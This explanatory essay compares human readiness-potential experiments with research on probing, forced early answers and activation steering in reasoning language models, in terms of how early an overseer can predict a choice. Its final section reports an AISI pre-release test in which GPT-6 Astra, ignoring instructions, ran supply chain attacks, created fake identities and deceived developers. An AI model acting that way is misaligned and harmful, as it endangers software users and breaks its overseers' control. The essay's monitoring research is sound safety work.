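In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage at the scalp that can begin a second or more before people move of their own accord. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) compared when it begins with when people become aware of wanting to move. The five students who provided usable data watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the spot had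 been when they first wanted to move.

On average, participants reported that they had felt the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. When all the movements in a series were spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, which was about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge.

This experiment did not predict individual movements, so it has no accuracy to compare with chance. The researchers could measure the signal only by averaging 40 recordings, which they aligned afterwards to the start of each movement. The reported times are also slightly unreliable. Participants gave times about 50 milliseconds too early for a pulse on the hand, and about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active for their own movements. These errors are too small to explain the gap, and correcting the first would widen it.

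In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues tried to predict which of two buttons people would press. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and analysed data from 12 of the 14 people they scanned. Participants watched a letter that changed every half second, pressed the left or right button whenever they felt the urge, and reported which letter had been showing when they decided. They usually reported deciding in the last second before the press.

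A classifier detected information about the coming choice seven seconds before the reported decision, in the frontopolar cortex at the front of the brain and in a region further back. Blood oxygen responds slowly to brain activity, so the researchers estimated that the true lead was up to ten seconds. According to the review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, such early predictions were right 55 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (2011), Bode, He and colleagues repeated the task with a more powerful scanner. The two teams overlap, so a repetition by another laboratory would be more independent.

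In 2011, Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded directly from single neurons in patients who had electrodes in their brains. The patients moved when they wished and reported when they first felt the urge to move. According to *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions*, activity in the medial frontal cortex, which helps to prepare movements, began increasing several hundred milliseconds before the urge. When patients chose which hand to move, the increase was larger on the opposite side of the brain, which controls that hand. Fried's group could predict individual movements from these neurons well above chance, but with a much shorter lead than Soon's seven seconds.

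### What 60 percent accuracy means

If a decoder, a classifier that reads choices from brain activity, is right 60 percent of the time, we can't tell from that figure alone how many of the choices were already settled. Every choice might still be open, with the brain leaning slightly towards one button. A fifth of the choices might be settled and perfectly readable while the others are coin tosses, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Or all the choices might be settled, but the scans are so blurred that the decoder misreads 40 percent of them.

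Soon's other results fit the first explanation best. The motor cortex contained information about the choice only around the time of the press. If people had unconsciously chosen a button seven seconds ahead, one would expect them to start preparing that hand, and the motor cortex would show it earlier. A person with a 60 to 40 bias towards the left button can still easily press the one on the right.

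This is weak even as a forecast. An overseer who correctly gives the favoured button a 0.6 chance every time has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while one who knows nothing and says 0.5 gets 0.25. An overseer without a scanner could do as well by looking at the last press, if the person switches buttons 60 percent of the time. Soon and colleagues argue that their decoder was not using such habits, because the sequences of presses looked random and the early signal appeared about 12 seconds after the previous trial ended.

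In a 2008 press release carried by the German science news service idw, the researchers said they did not know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether people can still reverse a decision that these regions have prepared.

### A build-up made of random fluctuations

Libet took the readiness potential to mark an unconscious decision to move. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that it results partly from averaging. In their model, activity in the motor areas rises and falls at random, and someone who has agreed to move at some point does so when the activity happens to cross a threshold. The model resembles the drift-diffusion model, except that the running total also decays. According to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, this model puts the decision about 150 milliseconds before the movement.

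Averaging can mislead. For example, a river's level rises and falls with the weather, and the river floods when the water passes the top of the bank. If we average the levels recorded in the days before each flood, we will see a smooth rise. But the river has risen on many other days and then gone down again, so the start of the average rise is not when a flood became inevitable.

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* that researchers look for a build-up of neural activity before each movement. They don't check how often a movement follows a build-up, which is what an overseer needs to know. Suppose someone moves 30 times, always after a build-up, and has another 70 similar build-ups that fade away. Averaging the activity before each movement would make the build-up look like a perfectly reliable sign, but an overseer who predicts a movement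 at every build-up will be right only 30 percent of the time.

A fair test compares waits that end in a movement with similar waits that don't. In scalp recordings, the two are hardly distinguishable until about a tenth of a second before the movement. Many decoding studies, including Fried's, have instead compared the moments before a movement with an earlier part of the same wait. This method can give high accuracy much earlier before the movement, but it also gives high accuracy on simulated noise that contains nothing to predict, because a slowly changing signal drifts over time.

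Schurger's group tested their account by occasionally playing a click that told people to move at once. The fastest responses tended to follow a build-up that had begun before the click. People could not have known when the click would come, but the result makes sense if they respond fastest when their brain activity is already near the threshold.

Noise may not be the whole explanation. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) compared people who chose when to skip a wait with people who skipped on instruction. Brain activity varied less from trial to trial as self-initiated skips approached, which suggests more consistent preparation. The model also includes a steady push towards moving, which represents the request to move at some point. Researchers still disagree about how much the noise contributes, a question examined in *Clarifying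 the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023).

### A game against a predictor

If the build-up is not yet a decision, people should be able to stop after it starts. *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a computer that signalled people to stop when it detected a readiness potential. The experiment is the closest laboratory counterpart to Frankfurt's Black, who waits for a sign before he intervenes.

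In the game that Schultze-Kraft (2016) describes in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*, a participant sat with one foot near a pedal. After a green light came on, they had to wait two seconds and could then press the pedal whenever they liked, unless the light turned red. They won points by pressing before the light changed and lost points by pressing after it. Electrodes recorded activity at the scalp and in the calf, and the calf recordings showed that the muscle became active on average 316 milliseconds before the press.

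In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers then trained a classifier for each participant to distinguish the last 1.2 seconds before the muscle became active from the 1.2 seconds before the green light. Twelve people took part, but two left at this point because the classifier did little better than chance on them, so the results come from ten people with readable signals.

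In the second stage, the classifier controlled the light without the participants' knowledge. It checked the latest 1.2 seconds of brain activity every 10 milliseconds and turned the light red when its output crossed a threshold. The researchers assumed that predictions more than a second before a movement were probably false alarms, so they set each person's threshold so that as many predictions as possible fell within the final second.

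Before the third stage, the experimenters told participants that the computer was trying to predict them, and asked them to be unpredictable. The participants' readiness potentials did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that people can't hide them, because the participants had been told that the predictions relied on their previous actions, so they had no reason to try to alter their brain activity.

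Each trial could end in one of four ways.

| Light | What the participant did | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Pressed the pedal | The computer missed the movement |
| Red | Pressed the pedal | The computer predicted it, but the participant did not stop |
| Red | Tensed the calf but did not press | The participant stopped after starting to move |
| Red | Showed no movement | The participant cancelled early, or the computer was wrong |

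The last row has the same problem as the invoice agent that the accountant halts at minute two. The researchers therefore kept the light green in 40 percent of the trials in the later stages, but recorded when the computer would have changed it. These silent trials show what people do after similar predictions when nobody intervenes.

### How late people could still stop

Participants could cancel a movement if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscle would have become active. If it turned red later, they started to move but could sometimes stop before pressing the pedal. The readiness potential typically starts about a second before the movement, so a person can still cancel the movement after the potential begins.

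This "point of no return" differs from a settling point, which depends only on the person's own deliberation. The experiment measured how late an outside signal could still stop the movement. Some participants may have been certain to press if left alone, and stopped only because the light changed. The 200 milliseconds also include the time needed to see the light and react. Schultze-Kraft describes an older model in which a process that starts the movement races against one that stops it. On that model, people may fail to stop because the stopping process started too late, even though a faster signal could still have worked.

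The exact limit depends on the method. *Probing for Intentions* reports that an earlier experiment by Matsuhashi and Hallett, which interrupted people with probes, put the limit at about 130 milliseconds. It also warns that such probes may disturb the process they are meant to measure. A conference paper, *Simulating the point of no return in human volitional action* (2025), offers a possible explanation for the limit. In its computer model, well-practised actions depend on circuits with strong positive feedback, and once activity in such a circuit begins to rise rapidly, it is hard to stop.

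An overseer who relies on the readiness potential would have at most about 0.8 seconds to detect it and get the person to stop, and would not know exactly when that time runs out. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* notes that the point of no return probably varies from trial to trial, and that it may be impossible to tell in a single trial whether someone has passed it. The paper therefore advises against using these signals to trigger critical actions, because the machine might carry out an action that the person would have reconsidered. Acting early is less risky if the overseer only wants to block an action, though it would cause some unnecessary interruptions.

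The computer could only prompt people to stop, not force their choice as Black could. They had agreed to stop when prompted and would lose points if they didn't.

Libet thought that people might consciously veto actions that their brains had begun unconsciously. The game shows that people can cancel an action in response to a light, but not that they can do so unprompted. Unprompted cancellations might also be predictable. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, let 13 people choose whether to respond quickly to a cue or hold back briefly, and found that earlier brain activity predicted the decision to hold back.

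### Choices that matter

In all these experiments, people had no particular reason to move at one time instead of another, or to press left instead of right. Maoz and colleagues compared such arbitrary choices with choices that had consequences. They had 18 people rate charities, then showed them the charities in pairs. In some blocks, participants chose which charity would receive a $1,000 donation. In others, both charities received $500 whichever key the participant pressed.

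| | Choosing who gets $1,000 | Pressing either key |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 2.3 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Choices that matched earlier ratings | 91% | 52% |
| Participants with a clear build-up before the press | 5 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

The readiness potential appeared as expected before arbitrary choices, but was absent or much weaker before consequential ones. The difference remained when the researchers compared the faster participants' consequential choices with the slower participants' arbitrary ones, so the longer response times for consequential choices probably don't explain it. The first analysis was inconclusive about whether the signal disappeared completely before consequential choices, but an analysis with a different baseline found moderate evidence that it did.

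Schurger's account can explain the difference. When nothing favours either key, random fluctuations may determine when and how someone presses. When $1,000 is at stake, the person's view of the charities mostly determines the choice. An overseer waiting for a readiness potential might therefore get a warning before a pointless key press and none before the choice it cares about. The researchers looked for only one signal, so consequential choices may still have other early signals in the brain.

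The ratings predicted the donations much better than early brain scans predicted the button presses in Soon's study. Participants gave the ratings before the main experiment began, and the ratings matched 91 percent of their choices. The figure was 99 percent when the two charities had very different ratings and 83 percent when the ratings were similar, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. For these choices, an overseer would learn a lot by asking people in advance what they value.

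It is therefore doubtful that findings about button presses carry over to real deliberation. Choices made for reasons may be easier to predict from those reasons and harder to detect from a build-up of activity before a movement. Even the choice between charities took only two or three seconds and used preferences that participants had already stated. None of these experiments followed someone through a decision that takes weeks, as new information arrives and preferences may change.

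## How early is an AI model's decision fixed while it reasons?

Researchers can examine a language model much more closely than a human brain, because they can record every activation, stop the model between any two words, and change its internal state while it runs. Yet their findings about when a model decides seem to conflict. In some experiments a probe can detect the choice before the model has written any reasoning, while in others it detects almost nothing until the reasoning is nearly over.

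### Four ways to look for a decision

Researchers could train a probe to estimate when the company's invoice agent settles on paying. They collect many finished runs, label each by whether the agent paid, and save the activations from the same position in every run, such as the last token before the reasoning. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of payment. Training adjusts the weights to fit the labels, and the researchers then test the probe on runs it has not seen. They can repeat this at later positions to see how the probe's accuracy changes.

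Studies usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random run that ended in payment above a random run that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent is going to pay ten of 1,000 invoices wrongly, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 scores all of them. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches nine of the ten will also flag about 147 of the other 990.

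Researchers can also cut the reasoning off after a certain sentence, insert the marker that ends it, add a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record what the model writes next. Repeating this after every sentence shows when the answer stops changing.

Forcing a model to answer early shows only what it would say if stopped, and a probe can pick up a leaning that doesn't last. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a model answered a question about the programming language Python 3. After the model had considered each option, the probe predicted, with 90 percent confidence, an answer that would have suited Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer.

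A third method uses another language model to read the trace so far and report which answer, if any, the first model has reached. This monitor doesn't need access to the first model's activations, but it can miss a decision that doesn't appear in the trace.

None of these methods shows that a signal inside the model affects the choice. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations. They average the activations from runs that ended in payment, subtract the average from runs that did not, and call the difference v. While the model runs, they replace its activations h with

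h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes towards payment and a negative one pushes away from it. If this changes the agent's choices and an equally large push in an unrelated direction does not, the direction probably matters to the choice.

### Choices that are readable before the first word

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B (4 billion and 9 billion parameters), on two benchmarks that pair a user's request with a list of tools. Probes applied just before the first token of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

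In more than 80 percent of runs, these early readings agreed with the readings at the end of the reasoning, which were almost perfect. In the others, either the model changed its decision or the first probe misread it.

The probes became noticeably worse about 5 percent of the way through the reasoning and recovered later. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty. But an overseer can keep what they read from the activations at the start, so on average more evidence can't make the choice harder to predict. The dip therefore reflects what a probe can find at a single token, whose activations early in the reasoning may mostly concern the sentence the model is writing.

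Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers that models had formed before they began to explain them. They asked five small models that can follow instructions but have no special training in reasoning to think step by step about yes-or-no questions. One question was whether a sentence about someone using an iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. The table compares the probes' AUROC just before the reasoning with how much the reasoning improved accuracy, averaged over the five models.

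| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1 point |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99 to 1.00 | None |
| Judging sentences about sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 10 points |

The early signal was strongest on tasks where reasoning made almost no difference. That makes sense, because if a model can answer a question immediately, its answer can be detected before it starts writing.

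Even an answer that was easy to predict early could change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted misleading reasoning, between 52 and 78 percent of answers about anachronisms changed, although the probes had predicted those answers almost perfectly in advance. The models would probably not have written such reasoning themselves, so their answers may have been settled in practice, but someone able to insert text into the reasoning could still have changed them.

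Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The AUROC for predicting its answer before it reasoned exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms, but on the other three tasks it was considerably lower than for the five smaller models. They suggest that a model trained to reason settles more of its answer during the reasoning trace. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues found strong early signals of tool calls in the same model, so how early a decision can be predicted depends on the type of question as well as the training.

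### Pushing the choice the other way

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered their two main models, using 100 test cases for each direction. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the model's choice on the two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL.

| Model and benchmark | Pushed away from calling a tool | Pushed towards calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
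| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no choices, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model.

The reasoning often adapted to the steering. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted that the tool didn't fit the request, then decided that the user must want the volume at 100 and called the tool. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. In 58 cases on When2Call, steering led Qwen3-4B to call a tool and the two models agreed on the type of change. They found invented facts, values or intentions in 53 of them.

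Such pushes reversed 26 to 62 percent of Qwen3-4B's choices when it reasoned, but only 18 to 29 percent with its reasoning switched off. The push acted on every token, so a longer trace gave it more chances to have an effect.

The steering experiments also provide only limited evidence about when the model decides, because both teams kept steering while it reasoned and while it wrote its final answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have affected the words of the answer directly, without changing any earlier decision. A better test of early commitment would steer the model only before the first token of reasoning.

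In the experiments by Cox and colleagues, steering a model in a random direction with the same strength also changed many answers, because a badly disturbed model starts to guess, and a guess on a yes-or-no question differs from the original answer half the time. Steering along the probe's direction consistently changed more. Some steered models invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated the facts correctly but gave an answer that contradicted them. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that they were. In GPT-OSS 20B, though, the probe's direction had hardly more effect than a random one, even on anachronisms, where the early signal was strong. So a signal can predict a reasoning model's answer without giving researchers a way to control it.

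### When the answer stops changing

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced a model to answer before it started reasoning and again after every sentence of its reasoning. Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32 percent of queries, averaged over four kinds of task. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

On multiple-choice questions and maths problems, the models' forced answers typically switched to another answer and back within a few sentences, several times per trace. The researchers therefore counted a change only if the new answer lasted for several sentences. The table shows the share of queries in which the answer ever changed by this measure, for Qwen3-4B and for GPT-OSS-20B on its high reasoning setting.

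| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 1% | 4% |
| Writing a search query | 37% | 3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 33% | 36% |
| Maths problems with numerical answers | 77% | 85% |

An average over these tasks depends heavily on their mix. A company whose agent only chose tools would conclude that nearly all the agent's choices were fixed at the start, while one whose agent solved maths problems would conclude the opposite. Datta and colleagues found that even on harder benchmarks, 32 to 67 percent of the reasoning came after the model last changed its answer.

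Scalena and colleagues measured the model's confidence in its forced answer as well as the answer itself. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. Every trace therefore has a boundary, even if confidence rises steadily, so the largest rise has to be compared with the others. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition maths problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer was usually fixed in one sentence.

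The boundary came after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning in Gemma-4-26B, depending on the task, and after 43 to 68 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. In many traces, the model first became confident of one or more other answers. On the maths problems, these traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to go through the same intermediate answers, so those answers were not random.

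Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text after the boundary still mattered by raising or lowering numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning by up to five, then forcing the model to answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survived changes before the boundary | Answer survived changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly mattered more. But the comparison may understate the later text's importance, because the model could still read the intact reasoning before it. Even so, changing half of the later numbers altered 28 percent of the answers. The model therefore does use the text after the boundary, although that text rarely changes the outcome when the model writes it normally.

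These boundaries are easy to find once the final answer is known, but an overseer watching a live run doesn't know whether the answer will change again. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise the boundary from the activations so far. On the type of maths problem used in training, the probe for GPT-OSS-20B responded at the boundary or within two sentences after it in 92 percent of traces, and too early in 6 percent. On other types of problem, the probes for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B responded too early in up to about a fifth of traces. An overseer who treated every signal as final would sometimes act on an answer that the model was about to drop.

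### Easy recall and hard science

Boppana and colleagues applied probes, forced answers and a monitor to the same traces from two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

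On the recall questions, probes and forced answers predicted the model's final answer well from the beginning, while the monitor could not predict it from the text until much later. On the science questions, all three methods were about as accurate as guessing at first and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how quickly the probe and the monitor improved as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means they improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy recall questions and 0.012 on the hard science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

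On easy questions, the final answer may still have been predictable without activations, even though the monitor was slow to start. The researchers told the monitor to report that no answer was available yet if the trace didn't support one, so that it wouldn't work out the answer itself. An overseer who knows the subject can work out the answer and use it to predict the model's, provided the model nearly always gets that kind of question right.

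In 215 of 522 runs on recall questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer stayed at or above 90 percent from the first step to the last. One of these questions was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed.

However, steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or realised something were less than half as common in these highly confident runs as in the others, so frequent second thoughts are some evidence that the model is uncertain. But they are a poor guide to when it decides, because Boppana and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether such steps came before or after shifts in the probe's confidence.

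The difficulty of a question can depend on the model. On the recall questions, the probe for the full DeepSeek-R1 was accurate almost from the start. The probe for a version with 1.5 billion parameters started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results, so size was not the only factor.

The probes for DeepSeek-R1 were also well calibrated. Stopping the model once a probe reached 95 percent confidence cut token use on recall questions by 68 percent and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. Even a calibrated forecast of 90 percent will sometimes be wrong, as it was on the Python question.

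### A choice that appears at the end

In *Why2Speak*, the model Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was appropriate at only about 13 percent of the moments in the data, such as when the group had accepted a false claim.

The researchers compared their probes with a simple classifier that read only the words of the conversation and had an AUROC of 0.631. The best probe was hardly better before the reasoning began, at 0.664. The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

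The activations before the reasoning did contain information about what kind of help the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition. A probe could identify it about 51 percent of the time, compared with about 29 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 34 percent. The model seems to have recognised the situation at once but taken longer to decide whether to speak.

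Forcing a model to answer before it finishes reasoning would be a misleading way to predict its decision. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B spoke at 99 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23 percent when it reasoned. Interrupting its reasoning also made it more likely to speak, so an early answer of "speak" would reveal little about what it was going to decide. When the researchers kept only the first half of the reasoning, many decisions changed, but even more changed when they replaced that half with meaningless filler of the same length. The difference shows that the content of the first half had a modest influence of its own.

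The estimate of the late jump is imprecise because the researchers sampled only four positions during the reasoning and used 196 examples. The choice could have formed at any point in the last quarter, and the last probe may partly reflect the written explanation. Complete conversations, unlike the short excerpts used for the main result, contained a modest early signal beyond what the text-only classifier could find, but it was much weaker than the signal at the end.

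The researchers also trained a version of Qwen3-8B to decide immediately without reasoning. A probe on the last prompt token had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text-only classifier. This shows their probes could find a decision when there was one. But in this version the last prompt token comes right before the choice, so it corresponds to the end of the reasoning in the original model, where the AUROC was also close to 1.

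### Predicting unsafe answers

Most of these choices have no bearing on safety, but Chan, Yong and Bach studied some that do in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025). Using fairly small open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and inspect, they tried to predict from part of the reasoning whether the final answer to a harmful request would be safe. A simple probe on the activations did better than methods that used only the text, and it worked well even early in the reasoning.

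This result is encouraging for an overseer who wants to stop a harmful answer before the model writes it. But it doesn't show whether the model had already decided, since a probe can do well just by detecting which requests are most likely to produce an unsafe answer.

Researchers have since tried to distinguish answers a model has settled on from those that could still change, for example in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* and the study by Jia and colleagues. This distinction matters to an overseer as much as a probe's accuracy, because a warning raised while the answer could still change will sometimes interrupt a model that was going to refuse.

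### Why the findings differ

Task difficulty explains much of the disagreement. A model can often recall a fact, spot an obvious anachronism or make a simple choice of tool without written working, so it can have an answer before the reasoning starts. Maths problems, logical deductions and graduate-level science questions usually have to be worked out in writing, so an early probe can at best detect which answer the model is leaning towards.

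Scalena and colleagues instead concluded that the position of the boundary depends mainly on the model family, not on difficulty. But they had removed every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning or in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This removed most of the easy questions, which would make any effect of difficulty harder to see.

The same filter makes commitment look later on average. Suppose a model settles 60 of 100 answers before the first word of its reasoning and the other 40 halfway through. The average settling point is 20 percent of the way through, but researchers who discard the 60 early answers will report 50 percent. Both figures are correct, but only the 20 percent figure describes what an overseer would see across all the model's work. Datta and colleagues kept such cases, which partly explains why their main result suggests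 earlier decisions.

Some early predictions may depend on the prompt alone. In When2Call, the list of tools can be empty, in which case anyone can predict that the model won't successfully call one. The second benchmark mixes requests that the available tools can't handle with simple requests that they can. A classifier that read only the prompt text could probably predict many of these choices, but the main results of Esakkiraja and colleagues don't include one for comparison. Their AUROC of 0.95 would be strong evidence of an early internal decision if such a classifier reached 0.6, but weak evidence if it reached 0.93.

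In *Why2Speak*, many of the moments that called for silence came from different sources than those that called for speaking, so a probe could tell the sources apart without detecting a decision. When the paper compared only similar cases, the early signal fell close to the level of the text-only classifier.

An overseer who only wants to predict the choice benefits when the prompt reveals it. The accountant doesn't need a probe to predict that the agent will pay an invoice from a supplier it always pays. The comparison matters when someone claims that the model has already decided, or that the reasoning it then writes doesn't affect the decision.

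The type of probe may also partly explain the late result. *Why2Speak* used probes that read one token at a time. Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes of this kind performed near chance on their traces, while probes that combined information from all the tokens so far worked well. The activations in *Why2Speak* might therefore have contained an earlier signal spread over many tokens. Testing this would require running the second kind of probe on the same conversations.

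Rerunning the models from many points in each trace would settle more of these questions, but it takes a lot of computing. Generating 50 continuations from each sentence of a 100-sentence trace would produce about as much text as 2,500 complete traces. Boppana and colleagues consider a thorough analysis of this kind too computationally demanding for very large models or long traces. An overseer could reduce the computing needed by using a probe to find a few likely turning points and rerunning the model only from those.

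Unlike the models in all these experiments, the invoice agent looks for information as it works, and at minute two it finds an email that makes payment more likely. Someone who reads its activations at minute zero can't learn what the email says. A choice that depends on what the agent discovers normally can't be settled before the discovery, so even an excellent probe couldn't read it earlier. In the studies of tool calls, the prompt contained the request and the list of tools from the start, and the model had to make only one choice. Scalena and colleagues note that they did not test agents or long tasks, where there may be no single boundary to find.

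It is also unclear how far the results apply to the most capable models. Researchers outside AI companies can train probes only on open-weight models, and most of those in these studies had 30 billion parameters or fewer. The comparison of different sizes of DeepSeek-R1 suggests that a stronger model may settle more questions before it starts to reason, because more of them are easy for it. The developer of a closed model could check this with its own probes. An outside overseer has to rely on the reasoning trace, if the company shows it. On easy questions, Boppana and colleagues' monitor recognised the answer in the trace well after their probes could detect it.

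## Can an overseer forecast what an AI agent would do in new situations?

A probe is applied to a run that has already begun. The company with the invoice agent also has to decide in advance whether to connect the agent to its bank account, so it needs to forecast what the agent would do with invoices that nobody has sent yet. This requires knowing the agent's disposition, which is how likely the agent is to make each choice in each kind of situation.

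A disposition is a long list of probabilities. The invoice agent might pay 98 percent of routine invoices, 60 percent of those with changed bank details, and 5 percent of those from suppliers that aren't on file. To estimate one of these probabilities, the company can run the agent n times in that kind of situation and count the payments. If the true probability is p, the estimate is typically off by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6 and 100 runs, this is about 0.05, so the estimate will usually be between 0.5 and 0.7. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

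More runs help only if the test situations resemble the ones the agent will meet. Suppose half of the emails that announce new bank details are polite and half are urgent, and the agent pays after 40 percent of the polite ones and 80 percent of the urgent ones. If the company tests a single polite email 1,000 times, it will get a precise figure of 40 percent, which is too low for the emails as a whole. Testing 100 different emails once each will give a rougher figure that is close to the correct 60 percent.

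### Why repeated runs differ

Most of the variation between runs comes from drawing tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

In practice, a language model often doesn't give the same answer to the same prompt every time, even at temperature 0. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. They got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, while eight said New York City.

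The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, and so does adding another 4. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1230 + 8, which rounds to 1240. A server processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the network adds its numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text then develops differently.

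Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that the order stays the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The rewritten operations are slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 responses in a speed test on a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. The number and type of processors can also change a model's answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worst in reasoning models, because a small difference in the first few tokens can grow into a different chain of thought.

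An overseer who runs a copy of an agent ahead of the original needs more than the same seed and inputs, because server load can affect rounding. If the copy runs on a quiet server and the original on a busy one, one may pay while the other asks the supplier. This hardly matters for estimating a disposition, because rounding adds little to the variation that sampling already causes. Removing all randomness would not turn the rates into 0 or 1 either, because an agent that always gives the same answer to the same email can still pay after 60 percent of the different emails that suppliers write.

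### The case of GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the results of its pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the model security work in a simulation and watched whether it attacked software outside the scope of the job. AISI was interested in supply chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install.

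According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

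An overseer who must predict whether Astra will attack in a single run should predict that it won't, and will be wrong 29 percent of the time. It is much easier to predict whether Astra will attack at least once in ten runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that it will is 1 − 0.708¹⁰, or 97 percent. For Sol, the chance is 48 percent.

The runs may not be independent, though. Suppose Astra always attacks in 29.2 percent of scenarios and never in the others. Ten runs in ten randomly chosen scenarios would still have a 97 percent chance of including at least one attack, but ten runs in the same scenario would have only a 29.2 percent chance. A company that repeatedly gives the agent one kind of job is closer to the second case, so it needs to know how much the rate varies between jobs.

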